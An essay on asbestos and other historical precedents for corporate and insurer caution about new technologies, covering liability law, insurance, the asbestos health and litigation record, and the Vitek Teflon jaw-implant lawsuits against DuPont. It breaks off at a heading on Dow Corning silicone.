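# Asbestos and Other Historical Analogies for Corporate Caution about New Technologies

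## How a past hazard becomes a reason for caution

Insurers, companies and critics often argue for caution about a new technology by comparing it to asbestos. James McCleary, a senior vice president at the American insurer W.R. Berkley, warned in the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 that carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic cylinders of carbon, might injure lungs and cause insurers heavy losses as asbestos did. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that builders and manufacturers once prized because it resists fire. Its dust causes lung disease and cancer, usually decades after people breathe it, and the resulting claims were the largest loss insurers had ever suffered from a single risk. According to Insurance Day's *Modelling liability risk on a named peril basis*, insurers that cover companies against injury claims have been asking since the early 2000s what the next asbestos will be.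 Nanotubes and mobile phones have both been candidates, and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the writer Cory Doctorow have compared artificial intelligence to asbestos. Medical implants, nuclear power and childhood vaccines are further precedents, with rather different lessons.

Such comparisons usually combine three arguments that need separate evidence. The hazard comparison holds that a new technology may do harm in the way an old one did. McCleary made it by citing a 2008 University of Edinburgh study in which long, thin nanotubes had the same effects in the abdomens of mice as long, thin asbestos fibres. The warning comparison holds that people are ignoring early warnings now as they did then. *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* (Schwarz-Plaschg, 2018) analyses a 2012 public discussion of nanotechnology in Vienna, where a consumer advocate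 remarked that observers had linked asbestos to lung disease by about 1900 and that the legal ban came only in 1990. The liability comparison holds that lawsuits and costs may follow the old pattern, whether or not the hazard is real. McCleary discussed the financial toll of asbestos at length, some $70 billion in claims and related costs by then, before he turned to nanotubes.

Each of these comparisons can hold while the other two fail, as an imaginary coating for frying pans shows. If its fumes scar the lungs after twenty years, but nobody had grounds to suspect this and the courts reject every claim for lack of proof, only the hazard comparison holds. If toxicologists raise an alarm and the maker ignores them, but large studies then find the coating safe before anyone sues, only the warning comparison holds. If the coating is harmless and no scientist ever thought otherwise, a frightening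 news report may still lead to ten thousand lawsuits, which cost money to defend even if the maker wins them all.

In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation in CT scans. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* recounts that the patients were harmed, but the courts cleared the scanners' manufacturers because hospitals had set the machines up wrongly. By contrast, the cost of defending lawsuits hurt American makers of light aircraft more than the cost of losing those suits.

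Analogies can still be useful. Schwarz-Plaschg notes that the comparison between nanotubes and asbestos first circulated without scientific evidence, yet helped scientists win funding for toxicology research. A resemblance between two fibres is a fair reason to run a test, but a much poorer reason to assume the result. People on both sides of an argument can also usually find a precedent. *Take a Little Risk?*, a historical paper on the regulation of nanotechnology, describes how the technology's proponents and opponents both drew on earlier controversies, including those over asbestos and nuclear power.

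### The law and insurance behind the fear

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused to others. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant took less than reasonable care. A sick worker must prove, for example, that a careful employer would have fitted fans to remove the dust. Strict liability, which applies to defective products and unusually dangerous activities, requires no proof of carelessness. *Product Liability*, a university textbook from VCU Pressbooks, justifies this rule on the grounds that some products put people at risk however careful the maker is, and the people they injure should have some way to seek compensation. American law moved from negligence towards strict liability for products from the 1960s. After that shift, a court could find a product defective even if it met the regulations in force when the company made it (Jones and Hunziker,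 1994, *Overview and Perspectives*).

In theory, strict liability and negligence lead a company to take the same precautions. Suppose a $10 guard on a machine removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50,000 injury. Without the guard, the expected harm is $50 per machine. Under strict liability, the maker pays for every injury, so it saves an average of $40 per machine by fitting the guard. Under negligence, it also fits the guard if a court would consider it careless to leave it off. The economist Kip Viscusi explains this logic in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* but doubts that it holds in American courts, because a company that cannot predict what damages a jury will award cannot calculate whether a precaution is worth its cost.

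A company can also be liable for failure to warn. Even a product designed as well as possible can count as defective if users were not adequately warned of a danger. The standard for an adequate warning is unsettled. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) criticizes the lack of stable standards and quotes Viscusi's view that warnings merely give the injured party "another test that producers can fail."

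Companies buy liability insurance to pay for their legal defence and any damages they owe. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the claim comes decades later, while a claims-made policy covers claims that people bring during its period, even if the harm happened earlier. If a laboratory worker inhales a toxic powder in 2026, then falls ill and sues in 2056, an occurrence policy from 2026 may have to pay, but a claims-made policy would have to be in force in 2056 to cover the claim.

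The thirty years in that example are the latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of harm. Long latency makes occurrence policies risky to sell, because an insurer that sets its price in 2026 may learn in 2056 that the price was far too low. Slow harm can also touch the policies of many different years, and lawyers dispute how to divide the bill. One answer, from a draft rule in The ALI Adviser's *Allocation in Long-Tail Harm Claims Covered by Occurrence-Based Policies*, is to spread the cost proportionally across the periods concerned.

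Insurers responded to slow harm partly with claims-made policies and partly with exclusions, which are clauses that remove a named kind of loss from cover. Pollution, for example, often goes undiscovered for decades. Milliman's *Don't Be Too Sure* describes how insurers first excluded gradual pollution from their general policies and later excluded all pollution, while they began to sell separate pollution cover in the late 1980s. An exclusion may therefore be a step towards a separate market for the excluded risk. W.R. Berkley, McCleary's company, has more recently proposed an exclusion for claims that involve any actual or alleged use of AI.

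Losses are correlated when one cause strikes many insured companies, so that an insurer cannot average them out. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss, expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. It will see more than twenty claims in a year less than once every five hundred years. If all 1,000 companies instead depend on one material that has a 1 percent chance per year of failing everywhere, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century.

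### From a lawsuit to a company's decision

The process typically begins with a court ruling or a scientific report. Loughran and Jones's *Artificial intelligence on trial* describes the pattern insurers are used to, in which a technology spreads slowly, information about its safety emerges gradually, and courts then make the people who profited from it pay. A ruling shows lawyers that a kind of claim can succeed, and a scientific report may give them the evidence to bring it.

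Claims then affect what insurers charge. In the United States, product liability cases other than asbestos rose fivefold between 1975 and 1985. Insurers were paying out more on general liability than they collected in premiums, and in the mid-1980s they raised their prices, by several hundred percent for some customers, and refused to cover others. Jones and Hunziker add that premiums had lagged behind losses until 1984, so part of the rise was catching up. Products had apparently not become more dangerous, a mismatch that Viscusi calls a puzzle. A jump in premiums may therefore not be good evidence about a hazard.

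The pressure then reaches boards, even at companies that nobody has sued. Business customers routinely refuse to deal with a supplier who cannot show proof of insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from outside product safety. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers that carried Iranian oil. Nearly all major ports require such insurance, so most shipowners stopped taking the cargo. CSIS concludes that for many businesses an activity without insurance is in effect prohibited. That seems right where a port or customer requires insurance, but too strong for a rich company that can set aside its own money for claims.

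Suppliers also worry that an injured person will sue whoever has the most money. A chemical company may earn a few cents from the material in a device and then spend millions defending itself over a design it had no part in. Lenders and investors react to liability too. A maker of aircraft parts told the National Academy of Engineering that liability had left its industry with fewer options for finance. Viscusi and Joni Hersch studied 29 product lawsuits and found that share prices fell significantly after awards against companies, and that newspaper reports of pending cases were enough to cause losses.

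It is hard to say how often the fear of liability changes what a company makes. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed corporate risk managers in 1987 and found that product liability hardly affected revenue or market share. But when it surveyed 500 chief executives a year later, a third reported that their companies had cancelled the introduction of a product because of liability, according to the Mackinac Center, an advocacy group that favours free markets. Legislators were debating limits on liability at the time, and the chief executives had an interest in the outcome, so they may have overstated the effect. However, risk managers may never hear of a product that the board dropped before anyone asked them to insure it.

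### What companies do out of caution

"Caution" covers very different kinds of behaviour, all of which can lower a company's liability but only some of which make anyone safer. A company may test its product more thoroughly, redesign it, add warnings, delay a launch, restrict sales to certain buyers, or leave the market. It may also keep quiet about evidence that could help an opponent in court, or lobby for legal protection.

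Testing and redesign have the best record. After the CT overdoses, manufacturers added dose displays and alerts, and they revived a neglected method of building images that could cut radiation by up to 80 to 90 percent in some uses. Patent applications on radiation safety more than doubled relative to other work on such devices. Brookings attributes this mainly to customers, who had become much more aware of radiation. The courts had cleared the manufacturers, but liability can have a similar effect. Steven Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, found that it encouraged companies to invest in safer designs for medical devices, but also led them to withdraw products that doctors generally thought beneficial.

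Withdrawing a product protects the public only if the product did more harm than good, or if people replace it with something safer. With light aircraft, the replacement may be less safe. Selling a plane as a kit shields the designer from many claims because the buyer becomes its legal manufacturer, but a contributor to the National Academy of Engineering volume implied that a plane built in somebody's garage is less safe than one from Cessna's factory.

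Liability has mixed effects on warnings and disclosure. In *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, a later study of medicines, Garber (2013) concluded that liability discourages companies from withholding safety information from regulators and doctors, but also encourages warnings that do not work. Car engineers told the National Academy of Engineering that they felt constrained about discussing safety improvements at all, because a lawyer can present an improved design as an admission that the old one was defective.

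Economists disagree about whether product liability does more good than harm. Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs raise spending on product research, while very high costs reduce it. Brookings takes this as evidence that liability on average promotes investment in safety. Viscusi, who puts more weight on the extreme cases, calls the overall record mixed and thinks the courts' treatment of new technologies has been harmful. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that liability adds little to safety for a wide range of products, since customers avoid products that hurt people and regulators already set standards.

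Their argument is most convincing for dangers that buyers can see. Viscusi accepts that people are more likely to underestimate hidden risks. A disease that takes thirty years to appear is especially well hidden, because neither customers nor workers will learn of it from experience in time to choose differently. Much then depends on what the manufacturer knows and whether it tells anyone.

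## Asbestos: what was known, who paid and when

Commercial mining of asbestos began at Thetford, in Canada, in 1879. Within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it, and British factory inspectors had begun to report sick workers. In "Asbestos", a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), Gee and Greenberg present those reports as warnings that officials and companies ignored for decades. Other historians reply that the reports look like clear warnings only in hindsight.

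### The medical evidence, 1898 to 1964

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a factory inspector in Britain, wrote in 1898 of the "evil effects" of asbestos dust. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane added that, "as might have been expected," the particles had proved injurious wherever they hung in the air of a workroom.

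A year later Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The patient said he was the only survivor of ten people from the carding room, where machines comb the fibres, and that the others had died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. Nobody checked the story of the dead colleagues, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles.

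Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers in Rochdale, died in 1924. The pathologist William Cooke described her scarred lungs in the *British Medical Journal*, and her doctor said he saw ten to twelve such cases a year. After another case turned up in a Glasgow hospital in 1928, the government ordered a study by Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an engineer. Merewether examined 363 asbestos workers and found that about a quarter had asbestosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Nobody with less than four years in the industry had it. Among those with twenty years or more, Gee and Greenberg put the share at 66 percent, while *Protecting the Workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998) puts it at four in five. Even the higher figure may be too low, because Merewether saw only people still well enough to work.

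The government responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust. Nobody had yet connected asbestos with cancer. Doctors in the United States, Britain and Germany reported lung cancers among asbestos workers during the 1930s and 1940s, and Germany began to compensate victims in 1943. In 1953 Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study deaths among its Rochdale workers. Doll found that those with twenty or more years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955.

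Research in South Africa showed that asbestos was even more dangerous, because a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the membranes around the lungs or abdominal organs. Doctors rarely saw the disease elsewhere, but J.C. Wagner, a pathologist, and a local doctor named Sleggs collected 47 cases there. They toured the mining districts to ask relatives and workmates about each patient, and in 1960 they reported that 45 of the 47 had been exposed to asbestos. Many had never worked with it, and some had only played on waste dumps as children.

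In the United States, Irving Selikoff found asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from a single factory. The company refused him its records, so he turned to a trade union. Selikoff (1964) drew on 1,522 union members in the New York area who fitted insulation in ships, buildings and other places. He examined 392 with at least twenty years' exposure and found that 339 (86 percent) had asbestosis. Lung cancer was seven times as common as normal. These men used asbestos products made by others, and no factory rule protected them. The British rules of 1931 also left such workers out, and Julian Peto, a leading researcher on asbestos cancers, later called the focus on factories a "stupid mistake".

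Tweedale and Hansen set the delay before each disease beside the dates of the main medical paper and of official recognition in Britain:

| Disease | Usual delay after exposure | Landmark paper | Compensation in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 15 years or more | 1924 | 1931 |
| Lung cancer | 20 years or more | 1955 | 1985 |
| Mesothelioma | 30 years or more | 1960 | 1966 |

### Why cleaner factories looked safe

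The long latency of asbestos diseases delayed the evidence of harm and made every improvement in working conditions look like a cure. Suppose a factory installs good fans in 1933 and a doctor studies its workers in 1955. Anyone hired after the fans were installed has breathed the cleaner air for at most 22 years. Lung cancer from asbestos usually takes 20 to 25 years to appear and mesothelioma about 40, so hardly any of these people would be ill yet, even if the cleaner air were deadly. The doctor will find nearly all the cancers among workers hired before the fans were installed, and the disease will seem to be disappearing with the old conditions. Researchers can't fairly test whether the 1933 air causes mesothelioma until the 1970s. By then the factory has better fans, and its managers can say that the new figures describe a workplace that no longer exists.

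Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Murray overlooked it in 1906 when he remarked on improved dust control. In 1955 Doll concluded that asbestosis and the lung cancers that accompanied it had become less common as workers spent fewer years in the pre-1933 conditions. This described his data correctly, but it could not show that the newer conditions were safe. A follow-up of the same factory, presented in New York in 1964, went further, suggesting that the special dangers of the work had possibly been "completely eliminated".

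Healthy old workers were also misleading evidence, because those who had died or become seriously ill were not there to be seen. In 1952 the company doctor at Turner Brothers visited Canadian asbestos mines and reported that he was told many men over 70 were still employed and vigorous. Gee heard a similar argument as a union safety adviser in the 1980s, when workers pointed to the pensioners who came to the factory's annual party. Deane had already explained the error in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade has its old survivors and that only comparative death rates could settle the matter. She also thought it practically impossible to collect those statistics in the time she had.

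Smoking made it even harder to assign a cause. In one study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five and smoking alone by ten, but the two together by more than fifty. A company could therefore blame cigarettes for a cancer that asbestos had made several times more likely. Calhoun and Hiller (1988), in *Coping with insidious injuries*, count this among the reasons Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, could postpone liability for so long. Its victims were also scattered across many workplaces, and most fell ill long after breathing the dust.

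### What companies knew and who bore the cost

Manufacturers had private evidence as well as the published papers. Johns-Manville studied 780 of its employees in 1949 and found lung changes in 534 of them, according to PRovoke Media's *Manville Trust* (1990). The company decided not to put warning labels on its products. Kenneth Smith, its medical director, began his explanation of that decision under oath in 1976 by saying that the corporation was in business to provide jobs. The industry also had two unpublished American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice.

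A study can go unpublished without being suppressed. *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* reconstructs a 1932 company survey in which 327 people, or 29 percent, had dust disease of the lungs. The survey never appeared in a journal and its original conclusions are lost, but documents from the time suggest that the researchers thought asbestosis was milder than silicosis, which stone dust causes. Nearly two-thirds of the sick workers had also breathed other dusts, mostly coal. It seems unlikely that the findings were covered up, because the company then received advice to warn its workers, X-ray new recruits and move anyone with disease to a less dusty area.

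The files of Turner & Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers, show that it resisted extending medical checks to more asbestos workers. Industry lobbying had limited the 1931 checks to certain "scheduled areas", which at Rochdale held about 500 people, or half the workforce. In 1932 Merewether found that packers and warehouse staff were also at risk and recommended including them. Turner & Newall proposed that the manufacturers meet before seeing the officials, "to arrange an organised line of resistance". That December, one of its directors wrote of "stretching the regulations to suit our own ends". Historians can read these letters because Chase Manhattan Bank's lawyers microfilmed a million company records while suing Turner & Newall over asbestos in the bank's New York skyscraper. The bank lost the case in 1995.

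For most of this period, the cost fell on workers and their families. The British compensation scheme excluded anyone who had left the industry before May 1931 and required others to claim within three years of leaving, although asbestosis usually took fifteen years or more to develop. Parliament did not abolish the time limit until 1948. Turner Brothers paid some widows £1 a week, and when the campaigner Nancy Tait, herself an asbestos widow, drew attention to this rate, it had hardly changed since the 1930s. The company's annual profit peaked at almost £9 million in 1965. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the asbestos rules between 1931 and 1968.

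### How the bill reached insurers

In the United States, a worker who falls ill can usually claim a fixed benefit through workers' compensation but cannot sue his employer. An insulator could, however, sue the companies that made the insulation. Clarence Borel, who had worked with such products in Texas for 33 years, sued several manufacturers after he developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. In 1973 a federal appeals court held them strictly liable. According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), the manufacturers had failed to test their products or use scientific knowledge that had been public for over thirty years. The products were therefore unreasonably dangerous to the people who used them.

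The old medical literature mattered even though Borel did not have to prove carelessness. Doctors had been describing the danger since the 1920s, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that nobody could have known of it. Lawyers could put the early papers before juries, and each successful case made the next easier to bring.

The manufacturers turned to their insurers, and the courts had to decide which policies applied. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, but it is not obvious when asbestosis happens. Suppose an insulator breathes dust from 1950 to 1965 and is diagnosed in 1980. If the harm happens at diagnosis, only the 1980 policy pays. In 1980 a federal appeals court held, in a case involving Forty-Eight Insulations, that the harm happens as the worker inhales the fibres, so the policies from 1950 to 1965 would apply. A year later, in a case involving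 the Keene Corporation, another court went further. It reasoned that fibres continue to damage the lungs after exposure ends, so every policy from first exposure to diagnosis could apply. In the example, that is 31 annual policies, and the manufacturer could claim the whole amount from any one of them, up to that policy's limit.

Courts elsewhere adopted narrower rules, but under the Keene decision an insurer might owe money on a policy it had sold in 1955 at a price that took no account of mesothelioma. It could not charge more for that policy retroactively, and excluding asbestos from new policies would not reduce what it owed on old ones. The losses were also correlated, because asbestos had harmed the customers of many insured companies.

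Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The law professor Richard Epstein noted in *Manville* that the company was operating profitably and had filed for protection from lawsuits. Bankruptcy stopped those suits while the company and its creditors negotiated. Such cases usually end with a trust that pays victims from the company's assets, but the trusts pay only a fraction of each claim's agreed value.

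Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, nearly collapsed in the early 1990s under American pollution claims, many of them for asbestos. Its capital came from individuals known as Names, who pledged everything they owned. Lloyd's closed each year's accounts by paying the members of a later year to take over any remaining claims, so a Name who joined in the 1980s could become responsible for policies sold decades before. According to the economist John Kay, most people at Lloyd's did not know they were taking on the asbestos risk.

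As the main producers went bankrupt, lawyers looked for other companies that could pay. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a RAND study by Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), is the best account of the litigation that followed. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people in the United States had filed claims against at least 8,400 defendants, and businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion. The litigation had spread from mining and manufacturing to textile, paper, glass and food companies, whose workers were around asbestos but did not routinely handle it. Defendants came from 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification. By mid-2004, at least 73 companies facing large numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy.

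Claimants received about 42 cents of every dollar spent. Defence costs took 31 cents, and the claimants' own lawyers and related expenses took 27. Of the $70 billion total, claimants therefore received about $29 billion, an average of about $40,000 for each person who had filed. The way this money was divided among them raised a serious problem of fairness. People without cancer brought 90 percent of new claims, and Carroll and colleagues cite some evidence that most of them could still carry on their daily activities. Their claims used up money that people with mesothelioma would need later.

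This spread also weakened the incentive to be careful that liability is supposed to create. A mining company that hid a medical survey and a food company whose pipes were insulated with asbestos could both be sued. Carroll and colleagues point out that if executives believe verdicts have little to do with their own conduct, they have no reason to change it. The later asbestos cases are poor evidence that the fear of lawsuits makes companies careful, although the earlier ones did punish concealment.

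Insurers and defendants are still paying asbestos claims. In December 2025, AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* kept the rating agency's estimate of insurers' ultimate asbestos losses at $100 billion. That figure covers insurers alone, after reinsurance, and includes money they have yet to pay, so it is not an update of RAND's $70 billion, which also counted defendants' own payments. Insurers recorded another $1.5 billion of asbestos losses in 2024, 37 percent more than the year before and the most in five years. Costs appear to have eased somewhat since then. Using defendants' own accounts, Stern and Wang (2026) found in *Snapshot Of Recent Trends In Asbestos Litigation 2026 Update* that the average cost of resolving a claim fell by 29 percent in 2025, the first decline in eight years.

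### The life insurers of 1918

Gee and Greenberg draw a lesson for insurers from a 1918 report. They write that American and Canadian insurance companies had by then seen enough proof of asbestos disease to refuse cover to asbestos workers. The industry, they say, later forgot this precaution, and asbestos claims did it enormous damage in the 1990s. The 1918 report does not support this story well, though the story appeals to anyone who wants insurers to be cautious about a new technology.

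In a bulletin on dusty trades (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1918), the statistician Frederick Hoffman wrote that life insurance companies generally declined asbestos workers because of the "assumed" unhealthy conditions of the industry. The Prudential, whose records he used, had only 13 deaths of asbestos workers on file, and he called such data insufficient for definite conclusions. He was worried about tuberculosis, which he thought asbestos dust made people more likely to catch, but three of the 13 had died of it, a slightly lower share than in the mineral-dust trades as a whole. The life insurers were right to be wary, but they were acting on a general suspicion of dusty work and had no particular knowledge of asbestos.

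Liability insurers were also selling a different product from life insurers. A life insurer pays when a worker dies, whatever the cause and whoever is to blame, so a dangerous job is reason enough to refuse him. A liability insurer pays when a court orders the manufacturer to compensate someone. In 1918 an insulation worker had little chance of winning such a case against a company that had never employed him, and the shift to strict liability was more than four decades away. An underwriter in 1950 could have known everything Merewether had published and still have considered the manufacturer a reasonable customer.

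Life insurers may not have forgotten the danger. In April 1957 the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957), a body of American life insurance staff, heard a paper on the health of asbestos workers. A surviving copy of the proceedings is stamped as a plaintiff's exhibit, so at least one lawyer later tried to use it in court. If one branch of the industry was still discussing the danger while another sold cover to manufacturers, it is more likely that the two did not share what they knew than that the industry forgot.

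That excuse for liability insurers becomes weaker with time. Selikoff's findings were public in 1964 and *Borel* was decided in 1973, yet Keene was still buying liability cover in the 1970s. By then an insurer had reason to ask about both the disease and the lawsuits. Insurers missed a change in the law that made others liable for a known disease, and remembering 1918 better would not have prevented that mistake.

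### Warnings or hindsight

Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, argues that historians have strung together scattered remarks about asbestos and made them look like an early warning. In 1899 the women inspectors' comments on asbestos took up fewer than six lines of a 536-page annual report. A standard 1902 book on dangerous trades mentioned the mineral once in 891 pages, and two later books by its editor, a leading specialist, left it out. The British asbestos industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921, and doctors easily confused asbestosis with tuberculosis. Bartrip says that the government acted quickly once Cooke and others had described the disease clearly, and that the trade unions were satisfied with the 1931 rules.

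Some of this is convincing. According to a later Home Office memorandum, before February 1928 the factory department knew of only two deaths that experts had blamed on asbestos dust. Officials had many other dusts to worry about, some of which were killing more people. Thomas Legge, the doctor who had seen the jagged particles under a microscope, wrote in his old age that, looking back in the light of present knowledge, it was impossible not to feel that opportunities had been "badly missed". Gee and Greenberg open their chapter with that sentence, while Bartrip stresses its opening words about present knowledge.

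But the inspectors had stronger evidence than the memorandum suggests. In 1910 Edgar Collis, a medical inspector, investigated an asbestos weaving factory with fewer than 40 workers and found that five people with phthisis, a wasting disease of the lungs, had died there in five years. That is at least 25 deaths per thousand workers a year. Among working men in England and Wales at the start of the century, tuberculosis of the lungs killed about three per thousand a year even in the worst-affected age group. Collis obtained better ventilation and annual medical examinations for that factory. The five deaths could have been chance, but the obvious next step was to count deaths at other factories. Officials inquired again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act, and nobody carried out a survey like Merewether's until 1928.

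Even at the time, there was reason to think more research was due. Hoffman, in America, read Collis's report and wrote in 1918 of an "urgent need" for a more extensive investigation. He was wrong about the disease and had almost no figures, but he saw that someone should collect them. The fairest complaint about the early years seems to be that the government did not carry out a modest study, which it could have afforded and which the evidence justified. The evidence before the 1920s did not justify a ban, and perhaps not even special regulations.

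After 1931 Bartrip's defence is harder to accept. He notes that recorded asbestos deaths in Britain doubled between 1931 and 1957 while imports grew more than sixfold, and concludes that the industry became safer for its size. But asbestos diseases take decades to develop, so the people who died in 1957 had mostly inhaled the dust in the 1930s or earlier, when the industry was much smaller. In a growing industry, the ratio of deaths to imports would fall for a while even if the dust stayed just as deadly. The officials and unions who praised the manufacturers in 1931 also had not seen the letters about stretching the regulations. Kay is sympathetic to Turner & Newall's managers and calls them neither villains nor saints, but thinks that even they had no defence once the link with mesothelioma was plain in the 1960s.

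A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated what would have happened if the Dutch government had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. Most experts accepted the mesothelioma evidence by 1965, so the comparison doesn't assume knowledge that people lacked. The study estimated that the earlier ban would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in costs. Greenpeace is a campaigning group, but the totals came from a Dutch ministry. If these figures are roughly right, most of the harm was still avoidable in 1965.

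Even then, there was a respectable case for continuing to use asbestos. Asbestos insulation and brake linings saved lives, and *The Lancet* wrote in 1967 that outlawing the material in all circumstances would be "ludicrous". But the journal greatly underestimated the number of deaths and offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable. Many American oil refineries had insulated with mineral wool since the 1940s and 1950s. Substitutes spread slowly, partly because asbestos cartels worked against them and partly because the price of asbestos did not include the cost of the illness it caused.

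### A manager's case for candour

Bill Sells, a former Johns-Manville manager, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1994 that the company had ruined itself through denial and secrecy. He thought more medical research, insistent warnings and a rigorous effort to reduce dust could have saved lives and "would probably have saved the stockholders, the industry and ..."

He is surely right that candour would have saved lives. Insulators who knew the danger could have worn masks, wetted the material or found other work. His argument about the shareholders is also plausible, at least if the company had started early. The *Borel* court blamed manufacturers for failing to test and to use what science already knew, and a company that had done both since the 1930s would have had a much better defence and fewer sick customers. Candour that began in 1964 would have come too late for everyone who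 had already breathed the dust. Kay doubts that even closing the business then would have spared a company its legal liability.

The claim about the product is the weakest. By 1986, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded that all three main types of asbestos cause cancer and that no safe level of exposure is known. If a few months near the dust can cause mesothelioma, honest research would probably have ended most uses of asbestos sooner. A manager who suspected this in 1950 had a reason to avoid such research, because it might protect the company from lawsuits in 1980 but could destroy its main business long before then.

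## Medical implants: what fear of lawsuits did to suppliers

Asbestos lawsuits eventually reached companies that had neither mined the mineral nor made anything from it. In the 1990s, lawsuits over medical implants similarly reached suppliers of raw material, but these companies could still leave the market. DuPont had sold a few cents' worth of Teflon for each artificial jaw disc made by Vitek, a small firm in Houston. When the discs crumbled and Vitek went bankrupt, hundreds of patients sued DuPont. DuPont won almost every case, but it and several other suppliers stopped selling material for any permanent implant.

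### Vitek's jaw implant

Charles Homsy, Vitek's founder, worked for DuPont as a chemical engineer from 1959 to 1966. He wanted to develop Teflon for use in the body, but DuPont doubted that it would make money and worried about product liability, according to the Oregon Court of Appeals in *Hoyt v. Vitek, Inc.* (1995). Homsy moved to a Houston hospital, where he invented Proplast, a spongy mix of Teflon and carbon that tissue could grow into. He founded Vitek in 1969 to sell it.

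Doctors already had reason to worry about Teflon in joints. A surgeon named Charnley had warned in *The Lancet* in 1963 that tissue was likely to react if a Teflon implant rubbed, and that the reaction might take two years to appear. A 1965 study found Teflon hip joints unsafe in dogs. DuPont knew of both. When Homsy ordered 60 pounds of Teflon resin in 1967, the company pointed him to Charnley's results, said it had not done the long-term studies that medical use required, and made the hospital accept full responsibility for the consequences. Homsy replied that the published studies were unfair to the material. He signed a second disclaimer, for Vitek, in 1977.

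He had some reason to be confident. The hip bears much more weight than the jaw, and Charnley had tested pure Teflon. Vitek's researchers evaluated Proplast implants in about 900 patients at 12 hospitals over five years, and the material seemed reliable. Two expert panels told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, that long-term trials had established its safety. In 1983 the FDA let Vitek sell a jaw disc with Proplast on one side and a slippery Teflon film on the other, because the disc was similar to products already on the market. The FDA cautioned Vitek that this was not an approval of the device.

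By the late 1980s surgeons could see that the film was wearing into particles. The body attacked the particles, and the inflammation eroded the surrounding bone. The Los Angeles Times' *TMJ Victims Blame Teflon Jaw Implants for Much Pain and Suffering* (1994) described one patient who had had 22 operations and others who could take only liquids. Vitek had sold about 26,000 discs, though Homsy thought surgeons had implanted only 10,000. He blamed poor surgery and careless patients for the failures. A surgeon who had testified for Vitek's side said he and his partners had put discs into 259 people, and that 126 of them still had the discs and were doing well. Even by his count, more than half the patients had lost their discs, were doing badly or were unaccounted for.

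### Why patients sued DuPont

Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. The settlement fund held $22 million for 2,300 claimants, or less than $10,000 each, and Homsy had moved to Switzerland. Vitek was what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages it owed. DuPont could pay, and the economists Galasso and Luo (2019) count 651 lawsuits against it, involving 1,605 patients and spouses, in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*

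The patients argued that the Teflon film was defective for use in a jaw, and that DuPont should have warned surgeons and patients directly. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), which combined about 280 cases. Teflon film is safe in pipe insulation and solar collectors, and Vitek chose to put it in a jaw. The judges reasoned that if a supplier had to foresee every misuse, it would need an expert in each of its customers' trades. A supplier can still be liable if its material is itself faulty, if it designed the part specially for that use, or if it had some control over the finished product.

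The patients' best evidence was that DuPont knew more than an ordinary supplier. In 1985 it discussed a partnership with Vitek. Its technical experts had doubts about how well Proplast devices worked in bone and joints, and they concluded that Vitek's technology might suit a small firm but expose a "deeper pocket" company to too much liability. DuPont declined the partnership in early 1986 but kept selling Teflon to Vitek until November 1989. The Oregon judges considered these facts but ruled for DuPont because it had no influence over the design.

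DuPont told reporters in 1994 that it had won 225 cases and was appealing its only loss. That loss was probably the Oregon case in which a court awarded $468,000 to a patient, Judy Hoyt, as reported in *DuPont*, an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. Galasso and Luo write that DuPont eventually won every suit that went to trial, so either the award did not stand or they missed it.

DuPont took ten years and spent more than $40 million to win. Each disc contained about five cents' worth of its material, so DuPont had earned roughly $1,300 from the 26,000 discs Vitek sold. To recover its legal costs from those sales, DuPont would have had to charge Vitek more than $1,500 for the Teflon in each disc, an implant that sold for as little as $50.

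### Dow Corning and silicone

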